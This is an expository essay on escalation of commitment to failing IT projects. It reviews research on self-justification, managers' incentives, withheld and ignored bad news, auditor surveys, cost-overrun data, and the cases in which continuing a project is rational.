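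Harrison and Harrell tested a similar argument in 1993. Keil and colleagues quote them as saying that a manager has an incentive to act against the employer's interest if discontinuing a project would hurt the manager's reputation and the manager has private information about how the project will perform. Harrison and Harrell's experiment varied both conditions, and participants were more inclined to continue an unprofitable project when both were present. Like Staw's students, the participants were playing a role, so the experiment shows that people understand and respond to the incentive, but not how large it is in a real job.

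Fox and Staw found in 1979 that "trapped administrators", who faced job insecurity and resistance to their policy, stayed more committed to a previous course of action than others did. Staw's research thus already included career pressure as well as the private wish to feel competent.

These explanations assume that stopping a project damages a manager's reputation. Umphres's Harvard dissertation (2020) tested that assumption in four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults. Participants rated people who escalated after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than people who did not. When there had been no earlier investment, the ratings reversed. The pattern also appeared when real money was at stake. A manager who expects to lose standing by stopping may therefore be right, at least with an audience that knows little about the project, though a board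 with reliable figures might judge differently.

### Sponsors, elected officials and contractors

The project manager often cannot stop a project alone. An executive sponsor, the senior manager who argued for the project and obtained its funding, may lose more from a cancellation than the project manager, since the business case carries the sponsor's name. Sponsors also have more say over whether the project continues. Documented private-sector cases are hard to find, partly because, as Keil and colleagues observe, companies and managers do not like to advertise their failures. Government projects are much better documented because auditors and legislators publish what went wrong.

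Voters see a cancellation immediately but may wait years to learn whether a finished project was worthwhile. Staw (1981) described a city sewer and drainage project involving 131 miles of tunnel shafts, reservoirs and pumping stations. Excavation was only 10 percent complete, the system would be useless until all of it was finished, and the work would take another 20 years and cost $11 billion. Few elected officials approving money at that stage could expect to be in office at the end, so they would suffer for cancelling but hardly at all for a later failure.

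Officials also defend continuation in public by appealing to money already spent. Arkes and Blumer opened their paper with Senator Denton's remark in November 1981 that terminating a project after investing $1.1 billion would be an "unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars." The quotation doesn't show whether he believed this or thought voters would, but it shows that an official can present continuing as the careful use of public money.

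Outside funding strengthens the incentive to continue. If the federal government paid 90 percent of the records system's costs, as it did for California's child support system, the owner would pay only $4 million of the remaining $40 million. An official who counted only local money would then continue at any chance of success above 4 percent, even if they had no reputation to protect and made no arithmetic mistake.

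A contractor's incentives depend on the type of contract. If the contractor on the records system recovers its costs plus a 10 percent fee, it earns $4 million by spending the remaining $40 million, whether or not the system works. If it has promised to finish for a fixed price and the organization owes it only another $30 million, it loses $10 million by finishing. It would then prefer to stop, unless abandoning the work would cost it more in damages and lost business.

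Staw (1981) gives the example of a company that won work after overestimating its ability to build an airplane brake to certain specifications at a given cost. Such a company might continue at a loss because failing to deliver would harm its reputation with a customer it hoped to serve again. In California, Lockheed stood to lose further work on the child support system and, once the state cancelled, faced a claim for damages. Lockheed therefore had something at stake, but this does not establish that it pressed the state to continue for that reason, and the state had its own reasons to continue.

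### Separating self-justification from self-interest

Both explanations predict that a manager who started a failing project will be slow to stop it, and that a replacement will find stopping easier because they have no earlier decision to justify and can leave the blame with their predecessor. Evidence that replacing managers reduces escalation would therefore not distinguish between the two explanations.

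A better test keeps the same person in charge and removes the threat to that person's career. If people escalate only from self-interest, they should then stop when the organization would want them to. If they escalate to justify themselves in private, they should continue too long even when nobody else will learn what they decided. Justification toward others is an intermediate case, since people may care what an audience thinks without expecting to lose money or a job.

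The mix of motives for persisting may change over time. Brockner and colleagues (1982) studied people caught in conflicts that became steadily more costly. Participants who were more anxious about how others saw them became more entrapped than less anxious ones when an audience arrived late in the conflict, but not when it arrived early. The researchers concluded that economic considerations matter more at the beginning and saving face matters more later. An experiment with only two decisions, like Staw's, might not capture much of this change.

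*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways of reducing commitment and found that making negative outcomes less threatening was among the most effective. This comes close to testing whether people escalate to protect their careers or their self-respect, but a less threatening failure is easier on both, so the result fits either explanation.

Experiments with real money show that some people persist even when it is against their self-interest. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had participants work to earn a lottery and then offered to exchange it for a plainly better one. Twenty-three percent kept the worse lottery. About a third of the effect came from the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one owns it. These participants gave up expected winnings and had no job to protect, so an agency model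 cannot explain their choice. But no earlier decision had gone wrong, so the experiment provides little evidence about self-justification either.

*Still in Search of the Sunk Cost Bias* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2020) came closer to Staw's question. Participants invested real money in two stages, and the researchers varied both the size of the first investment and who was responsible for it. According to Białek and colleagues' summary, the same people showed the usual sunk-cost effect in hypothetical questions and a reverse effect in their actual investments. If that finding is general, hypothetical scenarios may exaggerate how often people show the sunk-cost effect when only their own money is at stake.

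Surveys of project staff may be less realistic than they first seem. Meyer (2013), in *The critical point*, asked 81 employees and contractors of a South African mining company whether to continue a project that had run over budget, and 65 said yes. He also asked how far they agreed with various reasons for their choice. Five reasons mattered to those who chose to continue, including expectations of unplanned benefits but not worry about future career opportunities. However, people may be reluctant to admit to career worries, and a choice made in a questionnaire posed no risk to their careers.

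The larger difficulty is that many of them were right to continue. In one version, the company had spent 285 million rand of an expected 450 million, so finishing would cost another 165 million. The planned cost of 350 million and the promised return of 25 percent imply a benefit of 437.5 million. Finishing was therefore worth 272.5 million, compared with about 100 million in salvage from stopping, although the project would lose money as a whole. Meyer (2013), in *The psychology of project termination*, put a similar problem to 482 people with some experience of projects, and 308 chose to continue. In the latest of its five versions, the company could spend another $6 million for a benefit of $32.5 million, or stop and salvage $14 million. A project manager with nothing to justify and no career to protect could reasonably have chosen to continue.

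## How bad news is withheld or ignored

A board sometimes keeps funding a failing project because it does not know the project is failing. The self-interested manager in the previous section relied on this ignorance, but a board can also stay uninformed without anyone planning it. The first person to notice trouble in a large project usually works several levels below the people who control the money, and at each level someone can hold the warning back or soften it.

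Suppose a programmer on the records system finds that the software sometimes files one person's documents under another person's name. If the fault is as serious as it looks, the project's chance of success is 30 percent. To reach the board, the programmer's news would have to pass through a team leader, the project manager and the executive sponsor.

### Whether to speak up

The programmer may not be sure of the facts. Bad test data might have caused the error, or a week's work might fix it. Researchers who study software projects usually use a model that Dozier and Miceli published in 1985 for whistle-blowing in general to describe how people decide whether to report a problem. In this model, people who know of a problem first judge whether someone ought to report it, then whether they are responsible for reporting it, and these judgments affect how willing they are to speak.

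Even people who are sure of the facts dislike delivering bad news. *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects* (Park, 2007) traces the term "mum effect" to a 1970 laboratory experiment by Rosen and Tesser, in which people were more reluctant to pass on bad news than good. Rosen and Tesser later suggested that people keep quiet to protect themselves, to spare the recipient, or to comply with social norms.

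In *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) tested the whistle-blowing model on a troubled software project. They varied how much wrongdoing the participant had seen and how much harm would follow if the participant stayed quiet and the project failed. They asked separately about reporting inside and outside the organization. Their model explained a significant part of the variation in people's reluctance to report.

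*The Trouble with Troubled Projects* (Petter, Randolph and colleagues, 2016) repeated the original experiment almost exactly and reproduced only part of its findings. As in the original, people who thought someone should report the trouble felt more responsible for doing so, though only within the organization. But those who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell someone in their chain of command, the reverse of the original result. Seeing wrongdoing did not significantly affect how responsible people felt. Petter and colleagues suggest that company scandals, and the laws that followed them, may have changed how people respond.

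Park found that the size of the harm mattered. In one of his scenarios, participants discovered a bug in an investment program that could put all of a client's wealth into very risky penny stocks. It would ruin 99 percent of clients in one version and one in a billion in another. The boss disliked bad news, the company had fired people for bringing it, and nobody would ever know if the participant kept quiet. Across the experiment, willingness to report had a correlation of 0.57 with how serious participants thought the impact would be, compared with 0.24 for a questionnaire measure of personal morality. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.)

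Participants rated their willingness to tell the boss immediately at an average of 5.55 on a scale from 1 to 7. That is high, given that they had just read that the company fires people who do so. But the scenario was imaginary and they weren't risking their jobs, so fewer people might speak up in a real one.

Blame and time also affect whether people report bad news. Park, Im and Keil (2008), in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, varied whether an outside vendor was at fault and how urgently the problem needed attention. People were more willing to report when they could blame the vendor. Urgency also increased willingness, but only indirectly, by strengthening their belief that someone should report the problem and that they were responsible for doing so. Keil, Im and Mähring (2007), in *Reporting bad news on software projects*, found that a chance to shift blame significantly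 affected participants in the United States but not in South Korea. If the programmer wrote the faulty code and the launch is still a year away, both conditions make silence more likely.

### Optimistic summaries and status colors

If the programmer does speak up, the warning goes into the regular status reports, which managers often write for people with power over their careers. Snow, Keil and Wallace reviewed the records of 56 experienced software project managers. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, the managers wrote biased reports 60 percent of the time, and were more than twice as likely to make the project look too good as too bad. So at least 40 percent of the reports were too optimistic.

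An honest manager can also be wrong about how the project is going. Snow and Keil (2002), in *The challenge of accurate software project status reporting*, treated errors in judging a project's status and bias in reporting it as two separate stages. Later research suggested that pessimists give the most accurate reports, because their pessimism tends to offset their errors of judgment. If so, those errors must lean toward optimism, and the board would still get too favorable a picture even if managers stopped deliberately biasing their reports.

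Many organizations reduce the report further, to a color. Green usually means that a project is on track, amber that it has problems the team can handle, and red that it needs help from senior managers. A manager who expects to fix the filing fault can choose amber without lying. Combining the colors of a project's parts into one rating hides more. If nine parts of the records system are green and the filing software is red, amber may look like a fair summary, even though the nine parts are of little use if documents go into the wrong files.

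Project managers find it harder to be candid when a project's sponsor is powerful. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, project managers in one survey said that an executive's power over their careers strongly affected whether they biased their reports toward optimism. In another study, an interviewee said that telling an executive vice president to end a project he had championed for years would be "career suicide." When Iacovou, Thompson and Smith asked project managers about a recent project, those with less trust in the senior executive in charge misreported more.

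*Biased project status reports*, a survey of 91 professionals who worked on government systems, found more bias in reports on projects that were large, important or weakly controlled. A board may therefore get its least reliable reports on the projects where it has the most to lose. These surveys depend on people admitting to misreporting, and they cannot establish what caused it. Managers who misreport might, for example, call the executive untrustworthy to justify it.

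Small adjustments can add up to change the board's decision. Suppose the programmer, team leader, project manager and sponsor each raise the estimated chance of success by five percentage points before passing it on. An estimate of 30 percent then reaches the board as 50 percent. The board expects to gain $10 million by continuing the records system, when it should expect to lose $10 million. A board that knew about these increases could subtract 20 points from every estimate, but it would then cancel a sound project whose staff had honestly reported 50 percent.

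### How losses compound

Someone may also drop the warning altogether. If each of the four people passes it on with a probability of 0.7, the chance that the board hears it is:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24

The table shows how some changes would affect that figure.

| Arrangement | Chance the board hears the warning |
|---|---|
| Each of the four passes it on 70% of the time | 24% |
| One of the four always passes it on, the others 70% of the time | 34% |
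| Each of the four passes it on 90% of the time | 66% |
| Each passes it on 70% of the time, and an auditor has a separate 70% chance of finding the fault and telling the board | 77% |

Making one person completely reliable helps much less than opening a second route to the board. Without a second route, each of the four people would have to pass the warning on about 97 percent of the time for the board to have a 90 percent chance of hearing it.

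All these figures assume that one person's decision to pass on the warning does not change the chance that the next person will. This is probably untrue within an organization, because people watch what happens to colleagues who speak up. They may come to share a belief that speaking up is useless or dangerous, which researchers call a climate of silence. In another experiment, Park found that an organization's policies, its managers' practices and the demographic differences between employees and top managers all affected this climate, which affected people's willingness to report.

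Suppose people pass on warnings 95 percent of the time in half of all organizations and 45 percent of the time in the other half, so the average is still 70 percent. Boards in the first group would hear 81 percent of warnings, and boards in the second only 4 percent. The overall share of warnings that reach a board rises to 43 percent, but nearly all of them are in organizations where people already speak freely.

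Repeating the warning also helps less in a silent organization. If five people each start a separate warning, the board has a 75 percent chance of hearing at least one if the original 70 percent applies, but only a 19 percent chance in the silent organization. A board that has heard nothing therefore needs to know how people in the organization treat bad news before it takes the silence as reassurance.

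### When the board hears and carries on

Senior managers may ignore a warning even when it reaches them, which is known as the deaf effect. Keil and Robey (1999) introduced the term in *Turning Around Troubled Software Projects* after interviewing 42 information systems auditors. In this and later work, they described how frustrated auditors were when managers ignored their warnings or even fired them.

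Cuellar, Keil and Johnson (2006), in *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects*, varied the credibility of an auditor who warned about a failing project. Participants found the warning more relevant when the auditor was credible, and those who found it relevant were more willing to stop the project. Cuellar (2007), in *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response*, then had 105 undergraduates play project leaders who could launch a system or hold it for more testing. He varied whether the person reporting serious problems was credible and whether reporting them was part of that person's job. Both affected how relevant the students found the warning.

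Lee, Cuellar and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation*, likewise found that people tended to ignore a warning from someone who lacked credibility or had no official duty to give it. If the programmer who finds the filing fault writes directly to the board, nothing is lost in passing the warning up the chain, but the board might ignore it because the programmer has no official duty to warn them.

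Cuellar (2009), in *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*, found that decision-makers were more likely to ignore bad news when they had an illusion of control or saw their environment as highly politicized.

How people respond to bad news also depends on the messenger's relationship with management. In *Nudging with Descriptive Social Norms to Overcome the Deaf Effect*, students played an insurance executive whose nearly finished pension system would earn €60 million if it launched first and worked reliably, and nothing otherwise. An internal auditor found serious weaknesses in the testing and advised redirecting the project. Some students read that the auditor was a trusted partner of management, and others that he was an opponent who liked to expose failings. Those who read about a partner were less inclined to continue. The standardized coefficient was −0.441,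 which is a difference of roughly 0.9 standard deviations if the two groups were about equal in size.

The auditor also told some of the students that most of their peers redirected projects in these circumstances. This had a smaller effect, and it helped only when the auditor was a partner. The researchers analyzed 103 of the 171 students, after excluding 24 with unusable answers and 44 who failed a question about whether the message had mentioned their peers. The smaller effect in particular therefore needs to be replicated. The partnership result has more support, because Keil, Nuijten and Commandeur (2016) had already found it with both students and practitioners.

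These experiments do not show that discounting a messenger is always a mistake. The students who read about an opponent also read that he was not to be trusted, which is a reason to give his warning less weight. Suppose the records system's board, having heard the softened estimate, believes that the chance of success is 50 percent, and an auditor then warns that the project will fail. If this auditor gives such a warning about 80 percent of projects that go on to fail and 20 percent of those that succeed, the chance of success falls to:

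(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20 percent

Suppose a project has a 50 percent chance of success, and the board needs at least 40 percent to continue. If one auditor's warning lowers the chance below 40 percent, the board should stop. Another auditor warns about 90 percent of projects that fail and 80 percent of those that succeed. A warning from this auditor lowers the chance only to 47 percent, so the board should continue. A board makes a mistake when it judges the person giving a warning by rank or friendliness instead of by how often that person's earlier warnings were right.

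Both effects may have been at work before the failed launch of HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, on October 1, 2013. MIT Sloan Management Review cites press reports that an outside consulting firm gave a clear warning in late March, about six months before the launch, and that some high-ranking White House officials learned of its contents in April. Yet some lawmakers said that Congress had heard as late as September that the project was on track.

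### Taurus and the limits of better reporting

The London Stock Exchange's Taurus project is harder to explain by poor communication alone. It was meant to replace paper share certificates with electronic records. The Exchange abandoned it in March 1993 after spending about £75 million of its own money, and estimates of the total cost to London's financial firms ran to about £400 million. Helga Drummond's 1996 book on the project, *Escalation in Decision-Making*, is one of the few detailed case studies of an escalating software project.

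In Drummond's account, many people knew that Taurus was in trouble, but no one who doubted the project had the power to stop it alone. Those who could have stopped it together did not agree to do so. The Exchange was building the system for banks, brokers and share registrars with conflicting interests. An early design with a central register would have taken business from the registrars, and accommodating the different groups made the system much more complicated.

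People looking back on a collapse may remember their doubts as firmer than they were, so it is hard to tell how many people understood the problem at the time. Even so, the mum and deaf effects can't fully explain Taurus. A warning can end a project only if it reaches people who believe it and have enough authority and agreement to act.

For the records system, suppose the board hears the warning 24 percent of the time, believes it half the time, and can then agree to stop half the time. If these chances are independent, the organization stops the project in only 6 percent of cases.

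| Improvement | Board hears | Board believes | Board can agree to stop | Project stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Perfect reporting | 100% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Board always believes a true warning | 24% | 100% | 50% | 12% |
| Perfect reporting and belief | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Based on these figures, improving reporting is the best first step, but even perfect reporting would leave three out of four failing projects running. Better reporting would achieve much less in an organization like the one Drummond describes, where the bad news was already widely known.

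Some attempts to improve reporting also backfire. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, researchers who studied state government managers under an IT oversight board found several cases in which an audit team made reporting worse. Managers tried to hide a project's true status from the auditors. The auditors concluded that the managers were incompetent or deceptive and increased their scrutiny, so the managers hid more. The researchers recommend building trust between the two groups, asking people at different levels about a project, and having project managers report to a separate project office as well as to the sponsor.

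Automated monitoring could bypass some of the people in the chain by sending test results directly to the board. It would have helped with the filing fault only if someone had written a test for that fault. The project's managers might still choose which results count as red. And if the board members disagreed about whether to stop, as the interested parties did over Taurus, an accurate red rating would not resolve their disagreement.

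## Which explanations fit real IT projects

*Early termination of failing projects*, a paper on the Project Management Institute's website, criticizes most experiments on escalation for using people who do not make project decisions for a living. Keil and colleagues instead surveyed auditors about real software projects to find out how often such projects escalate and which of the proposed causes are present when they do.

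### The survey of auditors

The researchers mailed questionnaires to 2,231 members of the Information Systems Audit and Control Association in the United States, and 579 replied. They chose auditors because auditors can see a project's records and their careers seldom depend on its success. The respondents averaged 8.7 years of experience. About half had joined the project they described while the team was still planning it or working out its requirements.

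The researchers asked some auditors for a project that had escalated, and others for a completed project that had gone so smoothly that they never thought of stopping it. The two versions of the questionnaire were otherwise the same. The researchers assigned them at random, sending the escalation version to about 70 percent of the auditors.

Random assignment made the two groups of auditors comparable, but not the projects they described. Each auditor chose the project, and the instructions ensured that one group's projects were troubled and the other's were not.

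Keil and colleagues estimated how common escalation is from the answers of 361 auditors who had worked on at least five projects and had at least three years' experience. On average, the auditors said that 1.92 of their last five projects, or 38 percent, had escalated. They put the share at 30 percent for all the projects in their careers and 38 percent for IT projects in general. The researchers concluded that 30 to 40 percent of projects escalate to some degree.

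The three answers agree closely, but they could share a bias because the same people gave all three. Organizations may send auditors to troubled projects more often than to healthy ones, which would make the estimate too high. Organizations that employ auditors may also manage their projects better than most, which would make it too low.

Half of the escalated projects escalated for 15 months or more before the organization ended or redirected them. The average was higher, at 21 months, because a few lasted much longer, including one that escalated for 21 years. The table compares the outcomes of the two groups of projects. Its first two rows cover 243 escalated projects and 91 smooth ones.

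| Result | Escalated projects | Smooth projects |
|---|---|---|
| Completed and successful | 23% | 84% |
| Abandoned before completion | 18% | 4% |
| Over budget | 82% | 48% |
| Average budget overrun, where there was one | 156% | 18% |
| Behind schedule | 91% | 58% |
| Average schedule overrun, where there was one | 133% | 22% |

These differences do not show how much damage escalation did, because the auditors picked troubled projects for one group and trouble-free ones for the other. Measuring the damage would have required a comparison group of troubled projects that organizations promptly stopped or redirected.

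Nearly a quarter of the escalated projects succeeded, even though an auditor had thought they should stop or change course. Some may have succeeded because the organization eventually redirected them. For the records system, a 23 percent chance of success would still be too low to justify continuing, because the expected loss would be $17 million.

### Comparing the explanations

The auditors answered yes or no to statements about whoever was responsible for continuing the project. Two statements were about completion, one that this person took the attitude "we have come too far to quit now" and the other that they wanted to keep going because the end was so close. The sunk-cost statement was that the person had cited past investments as a reason to continue. Other statements covered hiding or distorting bad news (information asymmetry), putting self-interest or career first (goal conflict),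 and looking bad to others if the project ended (social self-justification).

The researchers reported their results as odds ratios. The odds of something are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it isn't. Suppose the decision-makers on 60 of 100 escalated projects said they had come too far to quit, compared with 20 of 100 on smooth projects. The odds are 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 in the first group and 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25 in the second, so the odds ratio is 1.5 ÷ 0.25 = 6. If the attitude were equally common in both groups, the ratio would be 1.

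Each ratio in the next table compares projects where every statement for an explanation was true with projects where none were, after adjusting for project size. The confidence interval is the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

| Explanation | Statements used | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion effect | 2 | 21.3 | 8.1 to 53.8 |
| Information asymmetry | 3 | 7.3 | 2.5 to 21.1 |
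| Sunk cost | 1 | 4.2 | 2.1 to 8.2 |
| Goal conflict | 3 | 3.7 | 1.2 to 11.5 |
| Social self-justification | 2 | 3.6 | 1.5 to 8.4 |
| Psychological self-justification | 2 | 1.2 (not significant) | 0.5 to 2.8 |

Keil and colleagues incorrectly describe an odds ratio of 21 as meaning that escalation becomes 21 times as likely. If 20 percent of projects without the completion attitude escalated, a ratio of 21.3 would imply that about 84 percent of those with it did, roughly four times the rate. Larger projects were also more likely to be in the escalated group, with odds ratios for size between 3.4 and 5.9.

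The intervals for the completion effect and information asymmetry overlap a good deal, so their order is uncertain. Because the researchers fitted a separate model for each theory, the survey did not test whether one explanation still mattered after accounting for the others, and several of the explanations tended to occur together.

Each model used about three quarters of the projects. The researchers then checked how well it classified the rest, known as the holdout sample.

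| Model | Escalated projects classified correctly | Smooth projects classified correctly | All projects classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion effect | 72% | 81% | 75% |
| Information asymmetry and goal conflict | 68% | 60% | 66% |
| Sunk cost | 83% | 38% | 70% |
| Social and psychological self-justification | 87% | 43% | 75% |

The overall figures are unimpressive, because about 73 percent of the projects in the sample had escalated and labeling every project as escalated would have been right just as often. But the completion model was much better than the others at recognizing projects that had not escalated, which would matter to an organization using it as a warning system. If 35 of every 100 projects escalate, the completion model would flag about 25 of those 35 and 12 of the other 65. The self-justification model would flag 30 of the 35 but also 37 of the other 65, so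 an organization that cancelled every project this model flagged would lose more good projects than bad ones.

Even the completion model would probably do worse in practice, because the survey's comparison group excluded the many real projects that are neither clearly failing nor free of trouble.

### Why the largest ratio may be too high

People seldom explain why they won't quit unless someone has suggested quitting. The auditors had never thought of stopping the smooth projects, and probably few others had either. The decision-makers on those projects might have felt just as strongly about finishing without ever having to say so.

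Suppose 60 percent of all decision-makers would say they had come too far to quit if someone proposed stopping. On escalated projects, someone always proposes it. The next table shows how the odds ratio changes when the proposal is less common on smooth projects.

| Smooth projects where someone proposes stopping | Smooth projects where the auditor hears the attitude | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 1.0 |
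| 50% | 30% | 3.5 |
| 20% | 12% | 11.0 |
| 10% | 6% | 23.5 |

The ratio in the last row is higher than the survey's, even though the wish to finish is equally common on both kinds of project and has no effect on which ones escalate.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the sunk-cost statement has the same weakness and produced a ratio of only 4.2. Part of the difference arises because the sunk-cost ratio depends on one statement and the completion ratio depends on two. In the researchers' model, if only one of the two completion statements is true, the odds rise by the square root of 21.3, or about 4.6 times, which is close to the sunk-cost figure. If the model had included only one completion statement, its ratio would probably have been between 4.6 and 21.3, since the two attitudes often went together.

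The survey measured sunk cost with only one statement. The researchers dropped a second, that there was "too much invested to quit", because the auditors' answers to it correlated at 0.74 with the completion measure. Even without it, the sunk-cost and completion measures correlated at 0.51. A manager who says "we have come too far to quit now" may also be thinking of the money. The completion ratio therefore probably includes some of the sunk-cost effect, and the survey cannot show how much.

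Hindsight could have raised several of the ratios. The same auditor judged that a project should have been stopped and described the motives of the person who kept it going, both some time after the events. An auditor who remembers a project as a fiasco may also remember its sponsor as evasive or selfish. Keil and colleagues point out that about half a dozen of their measures did not differ between escalated and smooth projects, so the auditors were not simply blaming the decision-maker for everything. But the ratio of 7.3 for information asymmetry may be too high for another reason. It is based on statements about hiding and distorting bad news, and the manager of a smooth project has little bad news to hide.

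The weak result for psychological self-justification is poor evidence against Staw's theory. Auditors cannot see whether someone is privately defending an old decision, so the researchers instead asked them whether the decision-maker had repeatedly expressed support for the project, and whether that person had started it or been heavily involved. The first was true of 86 percent of projects and the second of 71 percent, but both would also be true of most sponsors of successful projects.

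Both experiments and the survey support the completion effect. Conlon and Garland also found that completion mattered more than spending, in experiments that did not depend on people stating their reasons. The survey adds evidence that people responsible for real escalated projects often talk about being close to the end, but it does not reliably measure how much stronger this cause is than the others.

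### Why a cost overrun does not prove escalation

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) uses cost records, which do not depend on an auditor's memory or opinion, to compare estimated and actual costs for 4,677 completed IT projects. The median project finished on budget, and underruns were about as common as overruns. Yet the average overrun was 80 percent, because a few extreme cases pulled it up. The worst, a small software job budgeted at $1,500, cost $425,000 and alone added about six percentage points to the average.

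Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the overruns follow a power law. The share of projects that cost more than x times their estimate is proportional to x^−1.3, so each time x doubles, the share falls to about 41 percent of its previous value. Suppose the organization originally approved the records system at $50 million and now expects to spend twice that, $100 million. If the final cost exceeds $100 million, the power law implies a 41 percent chance that it will exceed $200 million.

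A few projects influence the average overrun so much that it varies widely between samples. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) reports an average of 27 percent for 1,471 projects, although one in six had overruns averaging 200 percent. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) reports an average of 73 percent for 5,360 projects. The higher figure does not mean that IT projects became less reliable after 2011, as the 2022 analysis found no significant change in overruns over the 13 years it covered.

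In the 2026 figures, IT projects had almost the same average overrun as hydroelectric dams, which averaged 75 percent. But only 18 percent of IT projects ran more than 50 percent over budget, compared with 37 percent of dams. Large overruns are less common in IT but more extreme when they happen. In *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025) compared IT with 22 other types of project and also found that extreme overruns dominate IT's cost risk.

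None of these figures measures escalation. A project may exceed its budget because the first estimate was too low, and still be worth finishing under the forward-looking rule. A project can also stay within budget and still be a mistake because nobody needs the result. In the auditor survey, 48 percent of the smooth projects went over budget, and nearly a fifth of the escalated projects did not.

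Extreme overruns could also come from dependencies between software components. In the 2022 paper, Flyvbjerg and colleagues simulated 5,000 projects, each with 300 components. In each project, a random component ran over its budget, and the overrun spread to every component that depended on it. The simulated overruns had a power-law tail like the real ones, although the simulation included no decisions about whether to continue a project. The researchers did not test this explanation on real projects. They also gave two components an unusually large number of connections and allowed a component's cost to rise by as much as 280 times, so some of the extreme results came from their assumptions.

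A real project cannot reach ten times its budget unless someone keeps approving the money, so many of the extreme cases may well have involved escalation. The cost data cannot settle this because they do not show when each overrun arose or what managers knew at the time. The 2022 data also leave out cancelled projects like California's child support system.

This research on costs does not replicate the auditor survey, because it records budgets rather than decisions. Keil and Mann presented the first survey results in 1997, so the estimate that 30 to 40 percent of projects escalate comes from software projects of the 1990s and earlier. A new survey could avoid the main weakness of the old one by comparing troubled projects that organizations continued with ones they stopped, because people on both kinds of project would have had to argue about whether to quit.

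## When continuing a troubled project is rational

Most of the auditors who described an escalated project already knew its outcome, but the people who kept funding it did not, and some of them may have taken a sensible risk that failed. Hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was after learning it, is a particular problem in the study of escalation because researchers often choose known failures as their cases.

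According to Tahmisoglu and Ganzetti's summary, Staw himself asked in *The Escalation of Commitment to a Course of Action* (1981) whether people are really prone to this error or whether observers are only labeling decisions that turned out badly. In *Rational Escalation* (2007), Chulkov argues that management researchers have implicitly agreed that the error is real and have underestimated the economic reasons for continuing.

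One of his examples is a computer manufacturer that Keil studied in 1995 under the invented name CompuSys. In 1981 it began building Config, a program to help sales representatives configure customers' orders without errors. By 1992, management had received fourteen pieces of news about the project. The first was good, the second ambiguous and the next eight bad. Three more ambiguous ones followed, then a final bad one, after which the company cancelled Config.

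Although Config looks like plain escalation on that list, the company analyzed the project's finances in 1982, 1985 and 1987, and each time the expected benefits exceeded the costs by more than $40 million, even after it discounted future sums by 20 percent a year. Managers who believed those figures were following the forward-looking rule. They had reason to trust them less as the bad news accumulated, since the same optimistic assumption could have inflated all three analyses. The last analysis was also five years old when the company stopped the project.

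### Paying to find out

Bowen argued in 1987 that people deciding whether to continue a troubled project often have ambiguous information about it, so continuing is not necessarily throwing good money after bad. According to *Information Systems Project Continuation in Escalation Situations* (Tiwana, Keil and Fichman, 2006), Keil and Flatto gave a more specific reason in 1999, suggesting that a troubled IT project may contain real options. A real option is a chance, without an obligation, to change a project's course later, for instance by expanding, postponing or abandoning it.

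The forward-looking rule rejected the records system because the organization had to commit the remaining $40 million all at once. Suppose it can instead spend $8 million on a first stage, such as converting one department's real records, and will then know for certain whether the system will work. It spends the other $32 million only if the answer is yes. The value of starting the first stage is:

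0.30 × ($100 million − $32 million) − $8 million = +$12.4 million

Full commitment was worth −$10 million. The $22.4 million difference comes from the 70 percent chance that the system doesn't work, in which case the organization keeps its last $32 million.

With this option, the organization should continue if the chance of success is above about 12 percent, instead of 40 percent. But it has to find out early whether the project will succeed. If it had to spend $30 million of the $40 million before finding out, starting would be worth −$3 million. Drummond's 2015 lecture *Knee deep in the big muddy* warns that being 90 percent complete may mean little if the hardest part comes last. In a project like that, the organization has little chance to learn before the money is spent.

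If 100 organizations took the $8 million bet, about 70 would discover that their system did not work and stop. An observer who studied only those 70 would see organizations that had put more money into a failing project although they knew the odds were poor. Yet the 100 organizations together could expect a net gain of $1.24 billion.

Few real tests are conclusive. If the first stage gives the right answer 85 percent of the time, whether or not the system works, its value falls to $6.0 million. If it is right less than about 71 percent of the time, the organization should stop the project without running the first stage.

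Chulkov built a computer model with a series of such stages. At each stage, a manager can stop, finish the project without more information, or pay for another signal about its chances. He counted a decision as escalation if the manager continued after a bad signal even though finishing had a negative expected value. Managers who always made the best available choice still escalated in a large share of cases, and they generally earned more than managers who stopped as soon as the expected value turned negative. They escalated more when the signals were more accurate, because waiting for the next signal was then more worthwhile.

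The model shows that continuing after bad news can be rational, but not how often real managers continue for this reason. Information was also cheap in the model. A signal cost 2 units and a further period of work cost 3, while a good project paid 200 and a bad one lost 100.

In another version, the manager suspects that some signals only repeat earlier ones. Auditors or consultants may follow each other's opinions, so several bad reports in a row may contain little more information than one. The manager would then be right to give the later reports less weight, though to an outsider this would look like the deaf effect.

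Stopping can also be expensive. When the construction director of Expo 86, the world's fair in Vancouver, recommended cancelling it in April 1984, cancellation would have cost $80 million. *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior* (Bowen and Radzicki, 1991) includes the costs and benefits of both stopping and finishing among the factors that may decide whether people recommit. If cancelling the records system meant paying $12 million in contract penalties, even full commitment, with its expected loss of $10 million, would be better than cancelling at once.

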